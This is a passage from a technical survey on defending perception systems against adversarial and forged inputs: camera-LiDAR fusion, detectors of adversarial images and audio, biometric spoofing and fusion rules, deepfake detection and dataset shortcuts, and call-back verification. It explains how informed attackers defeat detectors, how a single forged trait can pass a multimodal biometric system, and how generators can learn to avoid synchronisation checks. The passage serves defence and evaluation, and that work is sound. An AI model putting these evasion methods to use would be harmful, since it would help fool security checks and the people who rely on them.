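For vehicles, *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certified camera-LiDAR detectors against changes in the angle or distance of the car ahead, which alter both sensors' data together. In its best simulator result, detection was guaranteed in 100% of the rotation tests, 25 points more than with single-sensor networks. However, the certificate covers only real movements of a car, and a forger can produce data that no such movement would.

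*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes certifying a whole fusion system as still difficult, and Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, list fragile sensor fusion among the field's overlooked problems. Attacks have also advanced, and *AdvMTO* (2026) presents a method for designing objects that camera-LiDAR networks fail to detect even when the networks combine data from several moments. Such an object alters both sensors' data for as long as it is in view, so a certificate that allows only a few altered pixels or laser points would not cover it.

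## Classifiers with a single input: checks built from the same data

Many classifiers have no second sensor. A content filter receives one uploaded picture, and a voice assistant receives one recording. An attacker can alter either in a way that people don't notice but that makes the model give a wrong answer. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example, and to detect one they build a check from the input itself.

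When a classifier has only one input, researchers have built checks from that same data in four main ways: giving the input to another model, checking whether an object fits its scene, checking whether the input is consistent over time, and comparing a picture with many written descriptions. These checks detect most attacks by people who don't know about them, but they do much worse against attackers who do.

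### A second model

In *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018) compared the transcripts that several speech recognisers produced from one recording, an idea they took from the independently written programs that Knight and Leveson had tested. Their detector sends a recording to the recogniser it protects and to up to three others. It converts each transcript into a code for how the words sound, so that different spellings of the same sound still match, and scores the similarity of the codes from 0 to 1. A small classifier then decides whether the scores are low enough to indicate an attack.

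An attacker altered a recording of a speaker saying "I wish you wouldn't" so that the target, version 0.1.0 of Mozilla's DeepSpeech, transcribed it as "A sight for sore eyes". Google's and Amazon's recognisers both returned the original sentence. Even the next version of DeepSpeech returned "I wish you live".

The detector with three extra recognisers correctly classified 99.88% of 2,400 normal recordings and 2,400 altered ones. It made about six mistakes, roughly one false alarm and five missed attacks. With only one extra recogniser, accuracy was 98.9% to 99.7% if the recogniser was good, but it fell below 80% with Kaldi, which transcribed normal recordings poorly.

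Every altered recording in this test targeted only DeepSpeech 0.1.0. The result therefore shows that an attack on one recogniser seldom works on another, but not what happens when someone attacks two at once. The researchers tried and failed to make recordings that fooled two versions of DeepSpeech. To prepare for better attacks, they also trained the detector on invented similarity scores that represent recordings that fool several recognisers but not all of them.

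### Context and continuity

Stickers can make a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, but speed limit signs seldom stand beside a zebra crossing. In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) built a check that uses this kind of regularity. Their program describes each region that an object detector has marked in a picture, covering its appearance and its relation to the other regions and the whole scene. For each type of object, a separate neural network learns to compress these descriptions and rebuild them. If the detector labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the program gives the region's description to the speed limit network. That network has never learned to rebuild descriptions with a stop sign's surroundings, so it makes a large error, which raises an alarm.

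The researchers measured the check by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it rates a randomly chosen attacked input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The context check scored over 95% in most tests, at least 20% better than an earlier method that ignored context.

Their attacker could alter only one object or one patch of background. Even then, some false labels fit the scene. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (2021) describes a similar check that detected a horse mislabelled as a dining table but not a bus mislabelled as a car. The paper argues that such swaps do less harm, because a self-driving vehicle will avoid a car as readily as a bus. That is reasonable for collisions, but it wouldn't help a toll system that charges by vehicle type. *ADC* (2021) presents attacks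 designed to evade context checks.

A continuity check compares different moments of the same input, as *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* did with successive laser scans. A version for speech transcribes the first part of a recording by itself and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. For normal speech, the two should nearly match. A disturbance that an attacker calculated for the whole recording may no longer work on just part of it.

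Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated the speech check every time by designing recordings whose partial and full transcripts agreed. This extra requirement raised the typical size of the disturbance only from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 sound levels.

### A vision-language model as the second reader

CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, converts pictures and text into lists of numbers that can be compared. A photograph of a ship, for example, gets a high similarity score with the words "a photo of a ship". To classify a picture, CLIP scores it against every class name and chooses the name with the highest score. An attacker alters the picture until a wrong name scores highest.

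Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, reasoned that such an alteration would also disturb the picture's scores for descriptions that have nothing to do with the classes. Their detector compares each picture with 70 general descriptions in seven groups: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. It condenses the pattern of scores, or response profile, into 43 numbers. Of these, 28 record how strongly and how evenly the picture matches each group. Most of the others measure three things:

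- whether closely related descriptions get similar scores
- how far the scores for the two strongest groups are from those of normal pictures
- how much the scores change after a slight shift, blur or change of contrast

A small neural network, trained on normal and attacked pictures, turns the 43 numbers into one suspicion score. In one test, the group measurements with two summary figures detected 74% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 5%. Adding the stability measurements raised this to 88%, and the full set reached 93%. The stability measurements require the model to process four versions of each picture, so a check takes about 29 milliseconds, compared with 6 for a simple test of the model's confidence.

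Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the detector on three collections of small photographs, with three CLIP-style models and five attack methods. They also trained it on one attack method and tested it on the other four. In tests with one model, two of the collections and three attack methods, they let the attacker optimise against the detector.

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Same attack method in training and testing | 91.0–99.95% |
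| Attack methods absent from training | 90.1–99.8% |
| Attacker optimises against the detector, CIFAR-10 pictures | 76.9–82.4% |
| Attacker optimises against the detector, STL-10 pictures | 81.4–86.0% |

The second row shows that the detector learned more than the features specific to one attack. But those unseen attacks were designed only to change the classification, not to evade the detector. A much simpler test, which uses only the model's confidence in its answer, sometimes did as well. On Tiny-ImageNet, the third collection, it beat the response profile in six of 15 combinations of model and attack.

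Against the informed attacker, the average AUC was 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10. Four older detectors did worse, at 65–75%. When the same three attack methods were used without taking the detector into account, the average on CIFAR-10 was 99.5% for nearly the same model. On CIFAR-10, the chance that the detector rates a normal picture as more suspicious than an attacked one therefore rose from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 5.

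The study does not report a detection rate for the informed attacks at a fixed false alarm rate, but one can be roughly estimated from the AUC of 79.3%. If the suspicion scores of normal and attacked pictures follow bell curves of equal width, the check would detect about 31% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate and 12% at 1%. For the ordinary test, the same formula gives 93%, which matches the rate the researchers measured. Scores under an informed attack may follow a different pattern, so the 31% and 12% figures are only estimates.

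The detector also uses the model that the attacker is trying to fool, so an attacker who has a copy of that model already has most of the detector.

### One input, two readings

In all these checks, both results depend on data the attacker supplies. Adversarial examples also often transfer, meaning that an alteration calculated to fool one model fools another.

How often an attack on one model also fools another depends mainly on how similar the models are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) trained two networks of the same design on different pictures of handwritten digits. Attacks calculated on one network fooled the other 90% of the time, or 98% with about 15% more distortion. Attacks are harder to transfer between different designs. Zeng and colleagues cite a study in which attacks aimed at a particular wrong answer transferred to three well-known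 image classifiers 40%, 24% and 11% of the time.

Comparing two models misses an attack only when the same wrong answer transfers from one to the other. If an altered picture of a bus makes one model report a car and the other a boat, both are wrong, but the disagreement still raises an alarm. At a transfer rate of 24%, the comparison would catch about three-quarters of the attacks that fool the first model. However, an attacker who has both models can search directly for an alteration that produces the same wrong answer in both. Keeping the second model secret prevents this, unless the attacker can train a good imitation of it.

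A separate sensor changes what the attacker has to do. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) aims to protect harbours from uncrewed attack boats disguised as ordinary ones. Like PercepGuard, it compares an object's label with its movement, but it takes the movement from radar instead of the camera. If the camera's software labels a boat as recreational, the system checks whether the boat is moving, and approaching the protected site, faster than recreational boats normally do.

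Paint or a dummy crew can change the label but not the radar track, so the attacker has to make the boat move like the type it imitates. In simulated direct approaches at 15 to 20 knots, the check on approach speed flagged 94–95% of boats labelled recreational, while a check on speed alone flagged about 12%. Together, the two checks had a false alarm rate of 4.9% overall and 12.3% for recreational boats. An attacker who keeps the approach speed below the limit needs at least 31 minutes to cover six nautical miles. If the boat speeds up its approach late, however, the warning may come only about a minute before it arrives. These tests used recorded AIS tracks in place of radar data, and the attacks were simulated.

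Reifschneider also measured transfer by testing printed patches on images of attack boats. Patches designed on a related model hid 18–29% of the boats from the camera software, while patches tested on a different type of model hid 5–8%. Each figure comes from fewer than 40 images. None of the 420 attempts made an attack boat look like a harmless one, and a boat that only the camera misses still shows up on radar.

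### How informed attackers broke earlier detectors

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) states that the attacker must work from the finished design, because a defence that is changed after a test must be tested against a new attack.

Carlini and Wagner applied this standard to ten detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows it completely, and one who knows how it works but has to train a substitute. All ten failed against the attacker with complete knowledge. One detector, a network with an extra output for "adversarial", caught 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it, but every attack that took it into account succeeded, with only 10% more distortion.

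The detector that was hardest to fool ran the same network repeatedly, switching off random parts each time, and raised an alarm if the answers varied. It detected 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10's colour photographs by people who didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner beat it by finding alterations that gave the same wrong answer whichever parts were off. This took about five times as much distortion on the photographs, but the changes were still invisible.

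By 2020 most researchers were testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had passed such tests, and circumvented all of them. The original tests had often reused an attack designed for another defence or given the attacker the wrong goal.

One of the 13 defenses added random noise to a picture and checked whether the model's class scores stayed stable. Its developers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues then designed altered pictures whose scores resembled those of normal pictures from another class, and detection fell to 0%. The response-profile detector gets its largest single improvement from a related stability measurement, so its result against informed attackers needs particular scrutiny.

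Combining several models did not solve the problem either. One defence took a majority vote among three versions of a network that stored numbers at different precisions, and its accuracy under attack fell to 1.5%. Another used a group of networks trained to differ from one another, and its accuracy fell from 48% to zero, mostly because the new attack ran longer and used better settings. A few defences still gave some protection. One that trained a separate detector for each class was right 37% of the time under attack, down from 55% in the original test.

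### What a fair test requires

Carlini and Wagner ask developers to test their detectors against strong attacks, including one designed to fool the classifier and the detector together. They also ask developers to test on more than handwritten digits, release their code, and report both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. They recommend reporting the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 1%, because a single accuracy figure can make a useless detector look good. One method they tested could detect 70% of attacks on photographs only by also flagging 40% of normal photographs.

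Tramèr and colleagues add that each defence needs an attack designed by hand. AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks, can't be applied directly to many detectors because it is designed to fool the classifier but not to avoid an alarm. An informed attack should also do much better than an uninformed one, so they treat equal results as a warning that the informed attack is probably badly designed.

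The response-profile study meets part of this standard. It uses several collections of photographs and strong attacks, and its informed attack lowers the detector's AUC far more than the uninformed ones do. But the paper describes the informed attack in a single sentence, so its strength is hard to judge, and a better attack could lower the AUC further. The detector's high scores against AutoAttack, up to 99.9%, don't show how well it would withstand such an attack, because the AutoAttack tests targeted only the classification.

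Zeng and colleagues published their code and both error rates, but their invented similarity scores can't replace recordings designed to fool several recognisers. Li and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows everything about the object detector. An attacker who also knows about the context check and plans around it would be a stronger test.

Other researchers try to repair an attacked picture instead of flagging it. In *Self-Calibrated Consistency Can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) average CLIP's answers over several slightly changed versions of the picture. They then adjust the picture towards the description that the average favours and away from its closest rival. Across 16 datasets, this raised CLIP's average accuracy under a standard attack from 2.7% to 51.7%, and lowered its accuracy on normal pictures from 61.5% to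 60.2%. The attacker had full access to CLIP's weights, but a fair test by Tramèr and colleagues' standard would also require an attack that anticipates the repair.

### When a picture and its caption conflict

Many newer vision-language models answer questions about a picture and a text supplied together. An attacker may control only one of these inputs. The model could then act as its own consistency check, if it detects a conflict between them and uses that information.

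In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired pictures with false captions, such as a photograph of a dog with "A photo of a cat". They asked four open models, each with 7 billion parameters, to report the content of either the picture or the caption. In almost every case, the models were less accurate than when they received only the source they had to report. Most wrong answers came from the other source.

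The models differed in which source they followed. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision favoured the picture, even when the question was about the caption. Qwen2.5-VL often gave the caption's answer when asked about CIFAR pictures, but handled both sources about equally well on the other datasets. LLaVA-1.5 followed misleading captions on two of the five datasets. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will favour the picture over a false caption, or the reverse.

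The models' internal activity did reflect the conflict. Simple classifiers called probes, trained on this activity for one of the datasets, could recover both the picture's class and the caption's class. In the final layers, they could also tell matching pairs from conflicting ones with nearly perfect accuracy. The conflicting captions named a randomly chosen wrong class, so most conflicts were obvious, and a forger's subtler mismatch might be harder to detect.

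The information was present, but the models often failed to use it in their answers. Accuracy correlated strongly (0.94) with which source the last layer represented more distinctly. In Qwen2.5-VL, the researchers also found a component that favoured whichever source the question asked about. Multiplying its output by ten improved the answers on nearly all the datasets they checked. This helps a model report the source it was asked about, but raising an alarm would take a separate step, such as running the probe on each input and flagging the pairs it classes as conflicting.

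## Detecting forged faces, voices and videos

Each false caption in those tests gave a randomly chosen class, but someone who forges a face or voice chooses a target and tries to make every detail fit. The forger may want to fool a person, such as a clerk on a video call, or a biometric system, which recognises people by traits like face, fingerprint or voice.

### Matching a face and checking that it is live

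When a user enrols, a biometric system measures the face or finger and stores the result as a template. At each login it takes a new reading and scores how well it matches the template. Two readings of the same person always differ a little because the light, the pose or the dirt on the sensor changes, so the system accepts any score above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the false acceptance rate, which is the share of impostors who get in, but raises the false rejection rate, which is the share of genuine users turned away.

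A match score measures resemblance, so a good photograph of a person can pass as that person. *The Invisible Threat* (George and Marcel, 2025) cites tests in which face recognition networks accepted over 90% of forgeries, and more accurate systems were easier to fool. Many systems therefore add a liveness check, which tests whether a living person is in front of the sensor.

Liveness checks often use a second sensor. A depth sensor beside the colour camera shows that a printed photograph or a phone screen is flat. A near-infrared camera exposes many of the same forgeries because, as George and Marcel explain, ordinary screens and inkjet prints often don't show up in near-infrared images. A voice recognition system can detect a recording played through a loudspeaker by adding a camera and checking that the user's lips move in time with the speech.

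Each of these checks has a forgery that passes it. A mask has the depth of a face, some inks reflect infrared, and a video of the target talking has moving lips. George and Marcel tested systems that compare an infrared image from the login with a colour photograph on file, and found them still vulnerable to some forgeries. Photographs from a laser printer had the highest match scores. These systems took no colour image at login, so they could compare the infrared image only with the photograph on file.

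### How one forged trait can carry the total

Multimodal biometric systems combine several traits, often by adding their match scores. In the table, face and fingerprint scores each run from 0 to 1, and the system accepts a total of at least 1.0. Each trait would need a score of 0.5 if used alone.

| Person at the sensor | Face | Fingerprint | Total | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine user | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 | Yes |
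| Genuine user with a dirty finger | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Impostor without a forgery | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | No |
| Impostor with a perfect copy of the fingerprint | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | Yes |

The impostor's face score is clearly too low, but the copied fingerprint's high score offsets it. Raising the threshold to reject the impostor would also reject the genuine user with a dirty finger, who has the same total, and accepting such users is a main reason for combining traits. Requiring a score of at least 0.35 on each trait would separate the two in this example. It would also reject any genuine user with one very poor reading, just as the "both" rule for alarms misses more real cases.

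Forging one trait can be enough to fool a biometric system that checks several, though designers had long assumed that an attacker would need to forge them all. Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju (2009), in *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*, examined attacks that successfully forge only one trait. They simulated perfect forgeries by drawing the forged trait's match scores from those of genuine users. Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010), in *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, found that false acceptances rose sharply when an attacker forged either the face or the fingerprint. They also pointed out that each extra sensor gives an attacker another target.

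*Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks* (Akhtar, 2012) tested the same weakness with real forgeries. These included fingerprint copies made in four materials with the owners' cooperation, and photographs of faces printed on paper or shown on a laptop screen. No public dataset had forgeries of both the face and the fingerprints of the same people, so Akhtar randomly paired faces and fingerprints from different people.

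The next table gives the results for latex fingerprints and on-screen photographs. Akhtar set each threshold to accept 1% of impostors who don't forge anything.

| Fusion rule | Genuine users rejected | Impostors accepted, face forged | Impostors accepted, fingerprint forged | Impostors accepted, both forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 17.4% | 15.6% | 28.4% | 46.0% |
| Weighted sum | 5.1% | 2.2% | 64.9% | 67.8% |
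| Likelihood ratio | 5.5% | 1.2% | 64.9% | 66.4% |
| Extended likelihood ratio | 5.6% | 1.2% | 64.7% | 66.0% |

The weighted sum gives more weight to the trait that better separates genuine users from impostors, which here was the fingerprint. This makes the system more accurate when nobody forges anything, but also makes a forged fingerprint more effective. Forging the face as well added less than 3 points. The plain sum relied more on the face, so it stopped more forged fingerprints, but it rejected over three times as many genuine users.

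The quality of the forgery mattered as much as the rule. Silicone copies succeeded about 20% of the time against the last three rules, while simulated perfect copies succeeded about 95% of the time. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012) confirmed in *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks* that forging one trait can be enough, but warned that assuming perfect copies can be too pessimistic.

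In Akhtar's tests with silicone fingerprints and on-screen photographs, attackers who forged both traits still succeeded less often against a system that combined the traits than against one that used either trait alone. *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011) found in simulations that combined systems were generally, but not always, more robust than single-trait ones.

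### Fusion rules that allow for forgery

Rodrigues and colleagues proposed two new rules, one based on fuzzy logic and the other extending the likelihood ratio. The ordinary likelihood-ratio rule compares how often genuine users and impostors produce a given pair of scores, and assumes that impostors forge neither trait. The extended rule allows for impostors who have successfully forged one or both traits.

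Suppose a fingerprint score is 10,000 times as likely from the genuine user as from an ordinary impostor, while the face score is 50 times as likely from an impostor. The ordinary rule divides 10,000 by 50 to get a ratio of 200 in the user's favour. Now suppose 1 impostor in 500 has a perfect copy of the fingerprint and forges nothing else. Impostors then produce that fingerprint score about 21 times as often as before, so the ratio falls to about 9.5. With a threshold of 100, the ordinary rule accepts this person, but the extended rule, which accounts for such forgeries, doesn't. The extended rule would also reject a genuine user whose poor face image gave the same two scores.

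The designer has to guess how many impostors will forge a trait and how often they will succeed. In Akhtar's tests, the extended rule did no better than the ordinary one, which Akhtar attributes to the extended rule's assumption that successful forgeries are perfect. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because Akhtar left out the measure of each reading's quality that the original version of the extended rule also used.

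Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, replaced the perfect copy with a range of qualities. They noticed that real forgeries score somewhere between impostors and genuine users, so they modelled a forged score as

forged score = α × genuine score + (1 − α) × impostor score

where α varies randomly between 0 and 1. An α near 1 represents an excellent copy. A designer can vary the typical α to estimate how much damage an unfamiliar material might do, without making any forgeries. Biggio and colleagues report that the model reliably predicted the effect of face and fingerprint forgeries it had not been built on, and that fusion rules designed with it can give a better balance between security and false rejections.

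### Liveness checks on unfamiliar cameras and forgeries

A liveness check also has to work on cameras and forgeries that were not in its training data. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MMDG-Bench* with three datasets of colour, depth and infrared images, training each network on two datasets and testing it on the third. Their error measure averages the share of forgeries accepted and the share of live faces rejected, so guessing gives 50%.

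The best network overall had an average error of 14.4% across the three datasets, with 3.7% and 6.9% on two of them and 32.6% on the third, WMCA. The other networks had errors of 35% to 55% on WMCA. According to George and Marcel, WMCA includes fake heads and both rigid and flexible masks, which a depth sensor can't detect by their flatness. These forgeries may explain part of the result, but the cameras changed too, so the test doesn't show which change caused more of the errors.

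Zhan and colleagues also removed sensors from networks that had trained with all three.

| Sensors available | Best network's average error | Earlier method's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, depth and infrared | 14.4% | 20.4% |
| Colour and depth | 14.2% | 19.4% |
| Colour and infrared | 32.3% | 49.4% |
| Colour only | 31.6% | 63.6% |

Losing the depth sensor more than doubled the error, while losing the infrared camera made almost no difference. These networks had learned to rely heavily on depth, much as some driving networks rely on the camera. A system with three sensors may therefore have little protection against a forgery with realistic depth.

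Extra sensors can also make a check harder to transfer to a new setting. In *Multi-Modal Face Anti-Spoofing via Cross-Modal Feature Transitions*, Chong, Hsu and colleagues (2025) note that the gap between training and test data is often much larger for several sensors than for one, because each sensor type varies differently. When a sensor is missing, they propose learning substitute infrared and depth features from the colour image. This may help a network that expects three inputs, but it doesn't restore an independent check, because if a photograph fools the colour camera, the depth is estimated from the same misleading image.

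### Comparing a voice with the lips

A deepfake is a recording in which AI has altered or invented a person's face or voice. If the forger changes only one, the sound and picture may not match, so a detector can compare them.

One comparison checks whether the lips and the sound are in time. A network converts each video frame of the mouth, and the sound at that moment, into lists of numbers. Training on genuine videos teaches it to produce lists that match better when the lips and sound come from the same moment than from neighbouring moments. In a forged clip, the sound may match the lips poorly, or may best match lips a few frames earlier or later. At 25 frames a second, a delay of 80 milliseconds is a shift of two frames.

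A detector can also compare a transcript of the audio with a transcript that a second program produces by reading the lips. *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (2026) explains why checking timing may not be enough. Forgers can use software that redraws the mouth to fit new speech, which corrects the timing that a coarse check examines. Comparing transcripts can catch redrawn lips that move at the right moments but form the wrong words. Lip-reading limits this method, since words such as "bat" and "mat" look almost the same.

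*Sensors-Driven Multimodal Deepfake Detection* (Waseem, Shabbir and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that adjusts the weight it gives to sound and picture for each clip. It gave 72% of the weight to sound when the speech was synthetic, and 78% to the picture when the lips were altered. Its reported accuracy was 96.7% on the researchers' own data and 92.3% on FakeAVCeleb, a public dataset.

Comparing a video's sound with its picture can be less effective when a forger changes both the face and the voice. *Unsupervised Multimodal Deepfake Detection Using Intra- and Cross-Modal Inconsistencies* (2023) tested a detector that makes this comparison and also looks for inconsistencies within the sound and within the picture. On the FakeAVCeleb dataset, the comparison did worst on one group of videos with a fake face and a fake voice, while the other checks did best on that group. The detector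 therefore worked better with both kinds of check.

### Detectors that learned the dataset

High scores on the FakeAVCeleb dataset are hard to interpret because many of its forgeries begin with a very brief, accidental silence that the genuine videos lack. Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues (2024) identified this flaw in *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning*. The silence alone was enough to separate real from fake almost perfectly, both on FakeAVCeleb and on a second dataset, AV-Deepfake1M. Earlier detectors did worse once the researchers removed the silence.

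*DeepFake Doctor* (2025) found the silence in every type of FakeAVCeleb forgery that has a fake voice. A single program generated all of those voices, so even a detector that ignores the silence may have learned traits specific to that program. Smeu and colleagues train only on genuine videos, so their detector can't learn to rely on the silence in fake ones.

Audio-only datasets have a similar flaw in the opposite direction. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) describes work by Müller and colleagues on ASVspoof 2019, in which genuine recordings have longer silences at the start and end than forged ones. A detector that learned from ASVspoof to treat a long silence as a sign of a genuine voice would therefore apply the wrong rule to FakeAVCeleb.

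Testing on a second dataset doesn't always expose shortcuts such as file size. Astrid and Foteinopoulou (2026), in *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data*, tried to identify fakes without examining the audio or video. Dividing each file's size by its duration gave an AUC of 91% on the 1M-Deepfakes Detection Challenge dataset and 86% on FakeAVCeleb. A score calibrated on the first dataset worked just as well on the second. On a third dataset, DFDC, file size alone was no better than guessing.

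Detectors normally analyse the sound and picture after decoding, so file size isn't part of their input. Astrid and Foteinopoulou leave open whether the cause of the size difference also produces traces in the decoded video. If it does, a detector could learn those traces on one dataset and do well on another without recognising any forgery. The 92.3% that Waseem and colleagues measured on FakeAVCeleb is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

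### When one generator makes both

Older forgeries often combined a picture from one program with sound from another. *Omni-Judge* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3 generate both together, including dialogue. A match between lips and voice is therefore much weaker evidence that a clip is genuine, because a single system can make them match. The same problem arises when a single object misleads both a car's camera and its laser scanner.

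Video generators still match sound to picture imperfectly. *BRITE* (2026) asked them for implausible scenes and found that synchronisation was their weakest area overall. Sora 2 scored 0.76 for producing suitable sound but only 0.55 for synchronising it with the picture. In examples from *VideoASMR-Bench* (2025), which uses close-up videos of quiet sounds such as tapping, an AI judge accepted Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 clips as real when it received them without sound, but identified them as generated when the sound was included.

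This advantage may not last. *SyncReward* (2026) collected human ratings of synchronisation for 80,000 generated clips and used them to train a program that scores new clips. Developers can use that score as a training target, so generators can learn to avoid the errors that a synchronisation check detects.

A detector can test whether a video obeys physical laws as well as whether its sound matches its picture. *PIVOT* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that estimates quantities such as an object's height and the time of each sound, then checks them against the laws that apply to the scene. In one generated clip, a ball's successive rebounds rose from 0.64 to 0.75 metres, and the gaps between its impact sounds grew from 533 to 631 milliseconds. Both should shrink as a bouncing ball loses energy. The sound doesn't match the picture either, since a ball that rebounds 0.64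 metres stays in the air for about 720 milliseconds, longer than either gap, although an error in the estimated height could explain that.

Zheng and colleagues tested the program on real clips paired with clips from Veo 3.1 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. It was right 72% of the time on the Veo test and 70% on the Seedance test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which judged the clips directly, was right 57% and 54% of the time. With equal numbers of real and generated clips, the published scores imply that the program caught about 54% of the generated clips with a false alarm rate of 9–13%. Gemini caught 69–74% but flagged about 60% of the real clips. An alarm from the physics check is roughly 4 to 6 times as likely for a generated clip as for a real one, so it is useful evidence but far from proof.

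### Calling back on a known number

Astrid and Foteinopoulou cite a reported fraud in which a finance worker transferred 25 million US dollars after a video call that used deepfake impersonation. A video call provides both faces and voices, but they count as a single channel if one attacker supplies both.

Call-back verification checks a request through a channel outside the original call. The worker hangs up and phones the person who supposedly made the request, using a number the company already had on file. A more realistic face or voice on the first call doesn't help the attacker pass this check. SAC's officers used the same method in 1980 when they telephoned NORAD about the missiles on their screens.

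A call-back also gives the company more useful information than a deepfake detector, because the company can ask whether its executive wants the money sent. The detector only estimates whether AI made or altered the recording, but a fraudster can misuse a genuine recording, and an executive can send an honest message through a synthetic avatar.

Calling the executive back to confirm a payment request fails if the worker uses a phone number from the fraudulent message, if the attacker has taken over the executive's phone line, or if the person who answers is part of the fraud. An attacker who can divert the call could also answer with a cloned voice, so recognising the voice adds little assurance. If nobody answers, the payment has to wait.

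For large payments, it is safer to call back every time than only when a detector raises an alarm. Calling back only after alarms would take less staff time, but staff would never check the frauds that the detector missed. Because fraud is rare, most of the alarms would also be for genuine calls.

Call-backs work only when there is a known person to ask. If a video of a supposed explosion spreads online, an investigator has to check it against another source, such as an eyewitness or footage from an unrelated camera.

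## Wrong labels in training data, by accident or by tampering

A deepfake detector learns from videos that someone has labelled real or fake. If some labels are wrong, the detector learns from the errors, and a test set with the same kind of errors won't reveal the problem. Developers can check a doubtful label against labels from other people, a trained model's prediction or a second kind of data, as when researchers used ship broadcasts to label radar images. These checks suit honest mistakes, but the problem is harder when the system in training can change the measurements its developers use to judge it.

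### Several people labelling the same pictures

When several people label each picture, the Chair-Varshney rule could weight their votes if the developer knew each annotator's error rates. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the error rates and the true labels together, without any known answers to start from. It begins with the majority vote and then repeats two steps until the numbers stop changing:

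1. Treat the current best guesses as the truth, and calculate how often each annotator gives each label to each true class.
2. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each possible label for every picture.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal label 100 photographs as cats or dogs. All three agree on 45 of them. Ann disagrees with the other two on 13, Ben does on 21, and Cal does on 21. For simplicity, assume that cats and dogs are equally common and that each person is as accurate on cats as on dogs.

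Ann agrees with the majority vote on 87 photographs, and Ben and Cal agree with it on 79 each. Suppose Ann calls a photograph a cat and the other two call it a dog. Ann's answer favours a cat by 87 to 13, a ratio of 6.7. Ben's and Cal's answers each favour a dog by 79 to 21, and multiplying their ratios gives about 14.2. The probability of a cat is therefore 6.7 ÷ (6.7 + 14.2), or 32%. In the next round, this photograph counts as 0.32 of a cat and 0.68 of a dog.

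| Round | Ann's estimated accuracy | Ben's and Cal's estimated accuracy | Chance that Ann is right when she is alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 87% | 79% | 32% |
| Second | 85% | 74% | 41% |
| Final | 90% | 70% | 62% |

The method chooses Ann's labels over those of the other two because she agrees with each of them on 66 photographs, while they agree with each other on only 58. This suggests that she is the most accurate of the three.

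That reasoning requires conditional independence. If Ben had copied all of Cal's answers, the two would always have formed the majority. The method would then have rated both as perfect and Ann as right only 66% of the time. Annotators who follow the same faulty instructions can cause a similar error without copying anyone.

### Comparing labels with a model's predictions

Most large datasets have only one label per example, because collecting more would cost too much. Confident learning, a method by Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, uses a classifier as a second annotator. A classifier can memorise the wrong labels it was trained on, so the method divides the dataset into parts and predicts the labels of each part with a model trained on the others.

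The method also allows for a model that is more confident about some classes than others. For each class, it takes the examples with that label and averages the probability that the model gives to the class. Suppose this average is 90% for dogs and 70% for cats. If the model gives a photograph labelled "dog" a 75% probability of being a cat, the method counts it as a likely cat, because 75% is above the average for cats. If the model gives a photograph labelled "cat" an 80% probability of being a dog, the method doesn't flag the label, because 80% is below the average for dogs. The counts for every pair of classes show roughly how many labels are wrong and which classes the annotators confused.

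In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to flag likely label errors in the test sets of ten well-known datasets. They estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate was about 0.5% for the photographs in CIFAR-10, 6% for those in ImageNet and 10% for the sketches in QuickDraw. These figures are minimums because people reviewed only the flagged labels. The reviewers confirmed about half of the flagged errors, so deleting every flagged example would remove nearly as many correct labels as wrong ones.

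A model that predicts labels it wasn't trained on can't have memorised the individual mistakes in them, but it can still learn a consistent mistake. If the annotators labelled every fox as a dog, a model trained on any part of the dataset would learn that foxes are dogs. Its predictions would match the wrong labels, so the method would flag none of them.

### Comparing a picture with its caption

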